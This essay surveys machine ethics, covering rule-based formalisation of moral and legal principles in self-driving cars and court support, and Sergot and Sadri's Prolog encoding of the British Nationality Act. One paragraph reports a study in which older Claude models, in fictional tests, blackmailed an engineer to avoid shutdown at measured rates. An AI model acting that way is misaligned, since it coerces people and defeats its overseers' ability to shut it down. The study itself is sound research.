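# Writing ethical principles as explicit rules in symbolic AI for self-driving cars and court decision support

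## Moral rules a computer can reason with

Machine ethics is research on making computers and robots behave in morally acceptable ways. In one part of the field, researchers translate moral or legal principles into explicit rules, written in a language precise enough for a computer to process. They call this step formalisation. A program then applies the rules to particular situations. A program that applies readable rules to statements about the world is a symbolic system. People have built symbolic systems for self-driving cars and for judicial decision support, software that gives a judge a calculation, a recommendation or an argument but leaves the decision to the judge.

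Suppose a programmer wants a car to stop for people on crossings. The rule might have three lines:

```
IF    a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead
AND   the car can stop before the crossing
THEN  the car must stop
```

The first two lines contain predicates, which are properties or relations, such as "is a pedestrian", that must be true or false of a situation before the rule can apply. Given the facts that a pedestrian is on the crossing and that the car has room to stop, the program derives that the car must stop, much as a person infers "Socrates is mortal" from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man". If either fact is false, the program can derive nothing from this rule, including permission to drive on. The rule therefore gives no guidance for a car that cannot stop in time, and the programmer has to write more rules to cover that case.

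A neural network can learn similar behaviour from recordings of cars approaching crossings and of what their drivers did. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the drivers' behaviour. The finished network may brake very well, perhaps even in situations nobody thought to write a rule for. But no line in it corresponds to the duty to stop, so a regulator who wants to know whether the car will stop for someone in a wheelchair has to test it. With the three-line rule, the regulator can read the answer, or at least find where it is missing. Somebody still has to decide whether "pedestrian" covers a wheelchair user or a cyclist pushing a bicycle. Lawyers call this uncertainty about what an ordinary word covers "open texture".

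### Behaving well and applying a principle

A machine can behave well without containing any moral principle. The philosopher James Moor built a classification around this point in 2006 and restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine hands out the right amount of money without any representation of honesty, and a warning device in an aircraft alerts the pilots when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, determine what should be done, and resolve conflicts between principles in a way that fits the facts. Moor described such a machine as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics.

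Moor's scheme has two more categories, one at each end. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have moral consequences. A full ethical agent has consciousness and free will, as a normal adult human does. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, though they still seemed futuristic in 2007.

The line between implicit and explicit is not sharp, and Moor conceded that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. The crossing rule is a borderline case because it states only one duty, with nothing to weigh it against. A program with a dozen duties and a method for handling conflicts between them would be much more clearly explicit.

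In 2005, Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed the usual terms for describing where a machine's moral principles come from. In top-down design, people write a principle they already hold into the machine. In bottom-up design, the machine extracts a pattern from examples that people have labelled. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network this way in 2006 to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. Hybrid design combines the two approaches. A recent elder-care robot by Ramanayake and Nallur follows fixed rules but uses stored expert knowledge to decide when to bend them.

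Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) that designers of top-down systems have to interpret human knowledge before a machine can use it, and may lose or misrepresent some of it. A bottom-up system may learn the wrong rule from its examples, or fail on cases unlike them. Moor's distinction does not match the one between top-down and bottom-up systems, since Moor allowed that an explicit agent might get its ethical knowledge through training.

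### Duties and outcomes

Top-down designers mostly draw on two families of moral theory. Duty-based (deontological) ethics judges an act by whether it fits the moral rules or duties that apply. If John means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but tells her the truth by mistake, a follower of Kant will say John acted wrongly. Outcome-based (consequentialist) ethics holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. On this view John's intentions hardly matter, because Sally still got to work by the shortest route.

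Duties can be written fairly naturally as rules, and outcomes as numbers. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes Jeremy, an early outcome-based program that required its user to estimate how much pleasure or displeasure each possible action would bring to each person affected, and how likely that was. It then recommended the action with the greatest net pleasure. The arithmetic is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in making the estimates.

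### Must, may and must not

A rule about duties needs a way to express "must", which ordinary logic lacks. The closest it comes to the crossing rule is "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car stops". If the car drives straight through, that statement is false, as though the programmer had made a factual mistake, even though the fault lies in what the car did. Deontic logic adds operators, symbols that mark a statement as obligatory, forbidden or permitted. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses the usual letters O, F and P. O(stop) means that the car is obliged to stop. It can be true while the car is driving through, and the two facts together amount to a breach. In textbook deontic logic, each operator can define the others: F(stop) is the same as O(not stop), and P(stop) means that there is no obligation not to stop.

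This is still not enough for ordinary driving. Suppose a road worker standing on the crossing waves the car past. The worker is a person on foot on a crossing, so the rule yields O(stop). Another rule, that drivers may follow a road worker's signals, yields P(not stop). These contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including O(accelerate). Telling the program more about the worker does not help, because in classical logic new information never cancels an old conclusion.

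One fix is to write the exception into the rule, with an extra line such as "AND no road worker is waving the car on". Each further exception needs another line, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a rule that has to cover every exception becomes extremely long. Read strictly, the longer rule is also less safe, because the program must establish that no road worker is waving the car on before it can derive a duty to stop, and a dirty camera could prevent it from doing so.

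The other repair is to make the rule defeasible, meaning that it holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. The crossing rule keeps its three lines, and the programmer adds that the road-worker rule takes priority over it. The car now stops by default unless it has positive evidence of a signal. Defeasible deontic logic combines this treatment of exceptions with the deontic operators. Its reasoning resembles an argument, in which some rules support a conclusion and others attack it. It can also express compensatory obligations, which are duties that arise when someone breaks another duty, such as staying at the scene after a collision.

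Priorities can also order a whole list of rules. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics: a robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the others. Engineers have since ranked the duties of real cars. Asimov's ranking determines which law takes priority, but it does not limit the first law. Moor observed that a robot that took this law literally might have to travel the world preventing harm to strangers, or interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

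### From principle to verdict

Any system of this kind, whether for a car or a court, has to complete five steps: choose a principle, define its predicates, settle conflicts, ground the predicates and derive a verdict. The crossing rule alone shows where problems tend to arise.

Choosing which principle to encode is a moral or political decision, and software doesn't make it easier. Philosophers disagree on basic questions, and so does the public. Designers can use the law instead, since it has an official text, but as Tolmeijer and colleagues note, it doesn't cover most of everyday morality. For example, lying is legal in most contexts.

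Defining the predicates often involves ethical choices. One example is "can stop before the crossing". Leaving reaction time aside, a car at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 12 metres in an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. If the crossing is 20 metres away, the car must stop under the emergency definition, but the rule does not apply under the gentle one. Whoever picks the braking figure decides how much discomfort, and how much risk from the car behind, a passenger must bear for a pedestrian, probably without thinking of it as an ethical choice. People fill such gaps with common sense, and Moor thought computers' lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to the whole project.

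The way a program settles conflicts between rules can change the principle it follows. Zhong and colleagues describe a home robot that scored every possible action from −5 to 5 on each of Asimov's three laws and chose the action with the highest total. Asimov's laws are ranked so that no amount of obedience can make up for harm to a human, but adding the scores lets obedience offset harm. The robot therefore ran on a different principle from the one its designers started with, even though it used all three laws.

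The next step is grounding, which means deciding from sensor data or evidence whether a predicate holds in the actual situation. A self-driving car uses cameras, other sensors and software that classifies a shape as a person. In court, the evidence is testimony and documents, and the predicate may be one that no sensor can detect, such as "is at fault". Even a correct rule gives the wrong result if the program mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost.

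Computers are very good at deriving the verdict. Given the rules and the facts, the program applies the rules and can list every one it used. Researchers can sometimes also prove that a system always meets its specification. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that such a proof assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists, which depends on the earlier steps.

### What researchers had built by 2020, and since

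Tolmeijer and colleagues also made the most careful count of what the field had produced. They searched eight library databases, followed up the authors they found, and kept only papers that described an ethical system in enough detail to build it. They also required, citing Moor, that the system be explicitly sensitive to ethical variables. That left 49 papers describing 48 machines.

Most of the machines in the survey were top-down, a little less than a quarter were hybrids, and only about a tenth relied on learning alone. The survey concentrated on theories that people had programmed into the machine directly, which probably contributed to this result. Logical reasoning was the most common technique. Fifteen of the entries were purely duty-based, nine were purely outcome-based, and none relied solely on virtue ethics, which focuses on an agent's character.

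Only 27% of the machines processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare the case by hand, doing some or all of the grounding. More than half of the papers gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios, and few authors published their code. Nearly three quarters of the systems were not designed for a particular domain. Two were for cars and none were for courts, but the search terms were all variants of "machine ethics" and would have missed most research on law.

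Since then much of the effort has gone into systems that learn moral judgment. The best-known is Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations described in plain English. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million annotations of human moral judgments, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Delphi matched human judgments fairly well, but Zhong and colleagues report that users could change its answers by rewording the question. Critics also objected to using a record of people's opinions as a guide to what is right. Other researchers now study the moral judgments of general-purpose models, which were not built for ethical reasoning. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, 2025) found that the models' judgments broadly agreed and emphasised fairness and minimising harm. Such models can also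 explain their judgments at length, but these explanations are also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer, whereas a symbolic system can print the derivation that produced its verdict.

Symbolic work has continued alongside this, often combined with learning. *ApplE* (2025) offers a formal ontology of applied ethics, a structured vocabulary from which other systems can take predicates. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that machines that learn from numerical rewards lean towards outcome-based ethics because of how they are built, so it adds a component that reasons about norms.

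Probably the most important change for explicit rules is that language models are beginning to translate them into formal language. In a survey published in March 2025, Zhong and colleagues praised logic-based systems for their transparency but considered the need to encode all the relevant information by hand a major hurdle. Within months, *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* compared language models on that task. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over rules, includes a reference solution for every problem, written in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. It also cites work by Jurayj and colleagues from the same year in which language models reasoned better about statutes when paired with a Prolog solver. In that arrangement, the language model translates the statutes into a formal text that a person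 can read and correct, and the solver derives conclusions from it.

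## Why explicit rules are proposed for cars and courts

People who favour explicit rules argue that the public needs more than good behaviour from a machine that can run someone over or help keep someone in jail. They say people should also be able to inspect its principles, contest them, change them without retraining the system, prove that the machine follows them, and hold somebody responsible when it goes wrong. But writing principles as rules is slow, and a learned system may behave just as well without them.

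In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) trace most of these demands to one feature of learned systems. A typical system has a policy, a function that takes in a situation and outputs an action. Considerations about getting the job done and respecting other people are mixed together in that function, and nobody can examine one without the other. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem.

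### What people can do with readable rules

A regulator can read the crossing rule before any car runs on it. Some designers even treat a system as correct once the people affected have read and approved its rules. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, reject that idea because of a mistake in their own work. Their example was a smart home that could turn on the lights and start an evacuation if a fire broke out at night. It followed a formal version of the principle of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Dennis and Fisher scored having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity, and people's safety at +10. They expected the home to do both, but the program ruled this out. People could leave only if they could see, so the lights were a means to the evacuation, and their score of −1 made them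 a bad effect.

The designers of that program missed the consequence even though every line was readable. Once the failure appeared, however, they could trace it to one score and one condition. At first they could not agree on a repair, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights rather than as a means to anything.

A stated rule also makes a decision easier to contest, because someone can argue that the rule is wrong, that it does not cover the case, or that the program had the facts wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a trend in machine ethics towards reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Such an agent can justify a choice with little more than "it maximized the reward". The reward also reduces every moral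 consideration to a single number. Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you are saving a drowning child. You did the right thing, but you probably still owe the friend an apology. A program with two ranked rules keeps the promise on record as an overridden reason, which cannot be recovered from a total reward.

A programmer can change a principle by editing its rule and leaving the rest of the system as it is. Correcting a neural network is harder. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* that a network blends information from all its training data, so removing a bad part can disturb what it learned from the rest. An edited rule can also cause problems if it conflicts with existing rules.

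Explicit rules help less with answerability than they seem to. Dennis and Fisher say that responsibility lies with developers and deployers, since a program that applies moral rules is not a full moral agent. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) describes a design that puts decision-making and responsibility in one component and leaves fast reactions to others. After a crash, investigators could look up which rule that component applied and who approved it, but they might find that the car applied a good rule to a false belief that the road was clear. They would then have to examine the sensors and the software that interprets them, where there may be no rule to read. A court can also hold a manufacturer liable for a learned system.

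### Different needs on the road and in court

Unlike a court decision, a collision with a pedestrian cannot be reversed on appeal, so the most important checks on a car are those made before it goes on sale, by inspection and especially by proof. After a failure, the priority is to correct every other car with the same fault.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, use the example of a hospital robot to explain why designers want firm guarantees. The robot chooses whichever action has the greatest expected value. It is with a patient who needs resuscitation, but if it helps, it will not have enough power left to reach its charger. If it expects several more emergencies, it may calculate that it should leave this patient and recharge. Giving a life a higher value does not solve the problem, because the later patients'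 lives go up in value too. Baum and colleagues argue that people would not trust a robot they had seen turn away from a dying patient, and that explicit constraints should rule some actions out in advance. By the robot's own estimates, such a constraint may lead to more deaths.

Courts work slowly, give reasons and allow appeals. A judge who relies on software must be able to explain and defend its role in the decision to the parties, so it matters most that people can inspect and contest the software's output. Baum and colleagues say that systems advising judges must be open to scrutiny and that their outputs must be justifiable on request, which bare probabilities are not. A defendant can do little to challenge a secret formula, such as the one behind the commercial risk score COMPAS. Proof is less urgent here than in a car, because a judge decides whether to act on the program's output.

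Courts also have to treat like cases alike. A rule gives the same answer for any two people with the same inputs, and a learned model can do this too if nobody alters it between cases. But with an explicit rule, people can see which differences between defendants count. Neither program will treat like cases alike if two officials enter the same facts differently.

### An aircraft with ranked duties

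Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) made the best-known attempt to prove that a program always picks the most ethical plan available, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. Their work concerns an uncrewed aircraft, but the method could also apply to a car. This kind of formal verification proves that a model of a program meets a stated property in every situation the model covers. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster had described a prototype in an earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

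They start with four principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property. Breaking the first is worst and breaking the last is least bad. For each phase of flight, the designers turn these into specific concerns and give each a number, with larger numbers for worse violations. In one example the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land:

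| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), minimum-height rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | people (5), minimum-height rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), minimum-height rule (2) |

The program compares the worst violations first, which eliminates the field with people. The other two sites tie at 4, but the field with power lines also has a violation at 3, so the aircraft lands on the road. This is a lexicographic order, in which a lower rank matters only between options that tie on every higher rank.

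The agent program, written in a language called Ethan, stores beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for reaching them. Its ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, the aviation counterpart of traffic law. The program requests new plans from a separate planner only when the ordinary ones fail or run out, and the planner labels each new plan with the concerns it puts at risk. The ethical ranking therefore applies only in situations that the ordinary plans do not handle.

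Dennis and colleagues ran their proof on a case in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. If that fails, the planner has three alternatives. A left turn breaks the right-turn rule, a return to base risks hitting an aircraft, and an emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft or something on the ground and breaks the minimum-height rule. The researchers used a model checker, a tool that works through every possible run of a model, to cover all the cases in which the other aircraft appeared or vanished at any point and each plan worked or failed. They checked that whenever the chosen plan violated a concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. They split this property into four statements, one for each concern. All four held, and each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

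The four statements are slightly weaker than the claim that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. They would still hold if, after the left turn failed, the agent preferred the emergency landing to the return to base, because both risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish the full claim, but somebody has to think of those properties and write them down.

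Another example in the conference paper shows, probably by accident, the benefit of readable rules. An aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and it can swerve left into the runway lights, swerve right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as worst, and the agent turns left. The printed code reverses the ranks, so an agent that ran it under the paper's own convention would head for the manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip in the listing, and a careful reader can find it quickly. A proof that the agent follows its ranking would miss the error if the property being proved copied its ranks from the same list.

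The larger gap is between the model and the world. In the 2016 paper, the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs", and those beliefs may be false. Fisher told a workshop that verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does. People also hard-coded the prototype's planners for each scenario, so they had already decided which concerns each plan put at risk. The method records only whether a plan risks a violation, so it treats a remote chance of hitting a person as worse than the near-certain destruction of a power line. It also assumes that the designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. A car can easily be in a school zone and a work zone at once, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping contexts may leave some concerns unranked against each other.

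Even a perfect proof assumes that the ranking is right, so Dennis and Fisher recommend checking the ranking separately, using scenarios with a clear answer. For example, the smart home should evacuate in any fire, by day or night. These checks miss any mistakes that nobody thought to look for.

### GRACE and the learned agent inside it

GRACE, the architecture that Jahn and colleagues proposed in January 2026, keeps the learned agent but moves the moral reasoning out of it. A Moral Module applies prioritized, defeasible rules to work out which types of action, such as "report the risk of harm", are permissible. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the learned agent, then picks a concrete action, such as dialling a particular number. A Guard blocks the action if it does not belong to a permissible type. The Moral Advisor, a person or committee, can object to what the system did by stating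 what it should have done and why. The Moral Module then turns the objection into a new rule.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. The first is to protect private data, and the second, which has priority, is to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so only the privacy rule applies, and the assistant does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module then adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above the privacy rule, without any retraining.

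The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The new rule now conflicts with the rule about wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. The Moral Module permits either course, so the learned agent decides, perhaps by estimating how serious the danger is. Jahn and colleagues present this as a use for the agent's flexibility, but it leaves the hardest moral choice to the component that GRACE was supposed to constrain. The Advisor can add another priority afterwards, but that may be too late to help the patient.

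The Guard also has a grounding problem. In a car, it would have to decide whether a trajectory, a possible future path with its timing and speed, counts as giving way to a pedestrian before the car follows it. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings this check will be probabilistic at best. They report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but had not yet measured how reliably a full version follows its rules or how much the rules worsen its performance.

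### Learned drivers and principles in prose

The main alternative to explicit rules in cars is end-to-end driving, in which a neural network learns to drive directly from sensor data, without hand-written rules. Gros and colleagues used the company Wayve as their example. Its GAIA-1 model, which has over 9 billion parameters, learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London to predict how a street scene will continue. They objected that such systems cope badly with situations unlike their training data, that nobody can easily explain the systems' decisions in court, and that people cannot directly set the systems' ethical priorities. The first objection was about the technology of 2024, and learned systems have become far more general since. The other two would apply even to a car that drove very well, though fewer people would then need an explanation.

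Gros and colleagues note that developers of end-to-end driving systems can still use explicit rules to select training scenes, such as school zones, and to test whether the finished car stops for people at crossings. But a car could not run on rules alone, because symbolic systems handle large amounts of raw sensor data poorly. Gros and colleagues therefore want a hybrid system with explicit ethical goals.

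With language models, developers can instead write the principles in ordinary prose and train the model on them. Anthropic does this with its model Claude, using a document it calls a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older versions of Claude on fictional dilemmas in which the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about the users' own dilemmas worked as well as training on a set of test-like cases 28 times larger, and it also improved results on a broader audit.

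This seriously challenges the case for formal rules because it suggests that a model can learn a principle from readable prose and apply it to unfamiliar cases without anyone defining predicates. But a person who reads the constitution cannot derive from it what Claude will do. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful actions in scenarios their tests do not cover. They also found that training a model on cases similar to those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

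The proof about the aircraft covered every situation in a very small model, while Kutasov and colleagues sampled from a range of situations that nobody could list. The situations that arise for cars and in courts can't all be listed either, so a designer has to choose between proving something about a simplified model and collecting statistics about something closer to the real world, or find a way to combine the two.

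### Whether borrowed structure is enough

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, deny that any of these machines makes moral decisions. They argue that a computer manipulates symbols and numbers without understanding what they stand for. Labelling an image "cat" gives the computer no knowledge of real cats, and applying a predicate such as "is a person" would likewise give it no knowledge of people. Human moral thought draws on history, a lifetime of education and ideas about the good life, none of which designers can reduce to parameters. At best, machines "only borrow some structural aspects" of moral theories, such as a ranking of duties. Evans and colleagues apply this argument to both learned and symbolic systems.

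They think designers should keep trying. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve and ends up serving young men but never old women. It has no views about age or sex, but its behaviour is still discrimination, and somebody has to constrain it. They see machine ethics as the limits people impose so that a machine does as little harm as possible. Baum and colleagues similarly want a system that pursues its goals within moral constraints and behaves significantly better as a result, whether or not it implements a moral theory.

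This reply is mostly convincing for cars, because a pedestrian needs the car to stop whether or not anything inside it understands why. It is less convincing for courts, where the parties expect someone to have understood and weighed their arguments. Judicial decision support leaves that task to the judge, so borrowed structure may be enough for the software, provided that the judge examines its reasoning and does not adopt it out of habit.

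The lack of understanding matters in both settings when a rule produces an absurd result. Any of the smart home's designers could see that saving electricity did not justify leaving people in a burning house, but the program had no way to detect this. Dennis and Fisher suggest that systems which adapt to their users' values could recheck themselves against standard scenarios and flag conflicts. People would still have to write the scenarios.

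## The British Nationality Act as a computer program

Programmers who encode a statute do not have to choose the principle themselves. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student in the logic programming group around Robert Kowalski at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog rules. Sadri did the work in two months without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the project, which probably did more than any other to make the approach popular.

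The Act is 73 pages long, and Sadri covered about 50 of them in roughly 500 rules. By December 1983, the 150 or so rules on how people acquire citizenship were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The Act was in some ways easy to formalize because it was largely self-contained, it was so new that no case law had built up around it, and most of its questions depend on simple facts such as where and when someone was born. It was also controversial, and the group hoped a formal version would clarify some of the dispute.

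### One clause and one family

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom once the Act is in force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In slightly condensed form, the rule is:

```
X acquires British citizenship on date D under section 1(1)
IF    X was born in the UK on date D
AND   D is 1 January 1983 or later
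AND   on date D, X had a parent who was a British citizen
      or was settled in the UK
```

X and D are variables, so the rule can apply to anyone. Other rules define its terms. Two of them state that a mother is a parent and that a father is a parent, and others define "settled". The program works backwards from a question. To establish the first line, it must establish each line below it, and for each of those it tries other rules, stored facts and calculations. If these don't provide an answer, it asks the user.

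Sergot and colleagues show a session in which the user wants to know whether a boy called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, and the program prompts the user to identify his father. Instead of answering, the user types "why", and the program prints the chain of rules that led to the question: a father is a parent, and if a parent was a citizen on 3 May 1983, Peter would be a citizen under section 1(1).

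The user names William, who was born in 1952, too early to qualify under section 1(1). But section 11(1) gave citizenship to people who, just before the Act took effect, were citizens of the UK and Colonies with the right to live in the UK. The user confirms that William was one of them, and that Peter has neither renounced citizenship nor lost it by official order. The program outputs that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1).

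Typing "how" brings up the rule behind that answer and the four conditions that Peter met. The user can then ask how the program established any of the four, and keep asking until they reach the facts typed in at the start. Billi (2025), in *Legal Reasoning Through Factor-Based Reasoning and Argumentation in the Context of Explainability*, considers this kind of step-by-step reasoning the great strength of rule-based legal systems and a help to people who want to appeal. However, Billi had no pool of lawyers or citizens to test it with.

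Sadri's earlier version of the rule above concluded only that X "is a British citizen". But section 1(3) gives certain people a right to register if they are not citizens under the first two subsections, so the program had to record which subsection had made someone a citizen. Because of later sections, every rule that mentioned a parent also needed a date. The Act counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, but a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, so a man can become a child's father, in the Act's sense, years after the birth.

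Sergot and colleagues compared this process to choosing axioms in mathematics. A mathematician can prove what follows from the axioms but has no equally rigorous way to show that they are the right ones. The researchers saw no alternative to trial and error, at least for existing statutes.

### Assuming false what nobody can prove

Statutes often state a general rule and list the exceptions separately. Section 11(2), for example, stops some people from becoming citizens under section 11(1). The program adds this exception as a condition in its rule for section 11(1): not [section 11(2) prevents X from acquiring citizenship]. It treats "not Q" as true when every way of proving Q has failed, a method called negation as failure.

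William therefore doesn't have to prove that he falls outside the exception. If a new fact later shows that he falls within it, the program no longer derives his citizenship. Negation as failure is thus a simple way to make a rule defeasible, but it depends on the "closed world" assumption that anything not known to be true is false. That assumption is reasonable when the Act lists all the exceptions, but risky when another statute may contain one that nobody has entered into the program. Sergot and colleagues concede that lawyers find it notoriously hard to identify every provision that might bear on a case.

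The method went wrong on abandoned babies. Section 1(2) covers a newborn found abandoned in the UK. Unless someone shows the contrary, the law presumes that the baby was born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled. The obvious translation has a double negative:

```
not [ X was not born to a qualifying parent ]
```

Suppose nobody knows who the parents are, and the program treats both negatives as failure to prove. It cannot prove that the baby had a qualifying parent, so it treats the statement inside the brackets, that the baby was not born to one, as true. The whole condition then fails, and the baby does not get the citizenship that the Act was meant to grant in such cases.

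The group replaced the inner negative with a condition that someone must positively establish. The program withholds citizenship on this ground only if someone has identified both parents and shown that neither qualified. It mostly has to rely on the user for the facts about the parents' status, because the Act contains too many routes to citizenship for anyone to write out all the ways of not having it. Sergot and colleagues call this "not entirely satisfactory". Writing the program also exposed an apparent gap in the Act. If the parents are found years later and neither qualified, the reason for the child's citizenship disappears, and the drafters had made no provision for that.

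### Good character and vehicles in the park

The Act leaves some conditions undefined, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and sufficient knowledge of English. The program can assume that such a condition holds and give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, or it can prompt the user for the answer. It treats official discretion in much the same way. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State to extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so the program has a second rule for the longer period, with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to apply it. The program has no rules for whether the Secretary of State should do so. Sergot and colleagues mention that rules of thumb drawn from past cases could narrow the vague terms, but they left reasoning from precedent out of this program.

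The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had given the standard example of open texture in a lecture published in 1958. A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful ones. A programmer can shrink the penumbra by listing what counts as a vehicle, but the list may leave out a machine that someone later brings to the park.

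Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a different case. Some local people want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is certainly a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to keep it out. Schauer, in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), explains that Fuller wanted to show that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. For Fuller, even the ban on ordinary cars depended on the rule's purpose.

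Fuller's truck is a worse problem for a program than Hart's bicycle. A user answering the question "Is it a vehicle?" will hesitate over the bicycle but correctly answer yes for the truck, and the program will then validly derive that the memorial is illegal. The programmer could add an exception for memorials, but only after thinking of them. Writing the rule's purpose into it, perhaps as "and it endangers people in the park", would add another vague predicate.

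Hart and Fuller both relied on what their readers would find obvious, and experimenters have since tested such intuitions. In one study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that had banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance after one ran around barking. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases. Among those given each case, 97% said that bringing in a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 7% said the same about a goldfish, and 48% said the same about a guide dog, which is a dog but not much of a nuisance.

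The same researchers then gave 200 volunteers four rules, including the one about the park, and separately varied whether someone violated a rule's wording and whether they defeated its purpose. Volunteers had an estimated 62% chance of judging that the rule was violated when someone broke only the wording, but a 22% chance when someone defeated only the purpose. The pattern was the same among the volunteers with legal training, who made up about half of the group.

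This seems to favour Hart, but the result depended on what the researchers asked. In a later experiment with 364 people, they also asked some volunteers whether the person in the story was morally to blame. Those volunteers rated breaking only the rule's wording as more of a violation than defeating only its purpose, by 4.58 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Volunteers who were not asked about blame rated the two almost equally, at 3.46 and 3.54. Perhaps people who have already expressed their moral view take the question about the rule to be about its wording. Other experimenters found that people strayed further from the literal rule under time pressure and moved back towards it when they had time to reflect.

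So a program that follows only the text applies rules much as many people do when they think carefully or keep the moral question separate. But in the guide dog case, about half of the people in the experiment would disagree with its answer, whichever one the programmer chose.

### One reading in the code

Philip Leith, a legal academic in Belfast, had been attacking logic programming in law since 1986. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) argues that lawyers defend rival readings of the same words rather than look up agreed rules, and that the result often depends on the judge, as barristers told Leith and a colleague in interviews. On this view, coded law is "static and conservative" because it doesn't keep changing as people interpret it. Leith also doubts that courts wanted such systems. A sentencing program for magistrates, designed by a researcher called Bainbridge,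 never got past the demonstration stage.

Much of this criticism addresses bigger claims than the nationality paper makes. Sergot and colleagues say that they had not tackled legal reasoning in general and wanted only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. Still, their program fixes particular readings of the Act. The Act treats a foundling as if the conditions of section 1(1) held, which suggests citizenship from birth. Because the date of birth may be unknown, the computer scientists made a small legal decision to date citizenship from the day someone finds the baby.

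The user's answers cause a more serious problem. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an assessment by a research project on computational law, points out that only courts and tribunals can settle authoritatively what a vague term means, and that a user's interpretation may differ from theirs. Suppose an official answers yes when the program asks whether an applicant is of good character. The explanation then lists good character among the satisfied conditions, alongside the date of birth, which makes a contestable judgment look like a fact even though the official has not had to give a reason for it.

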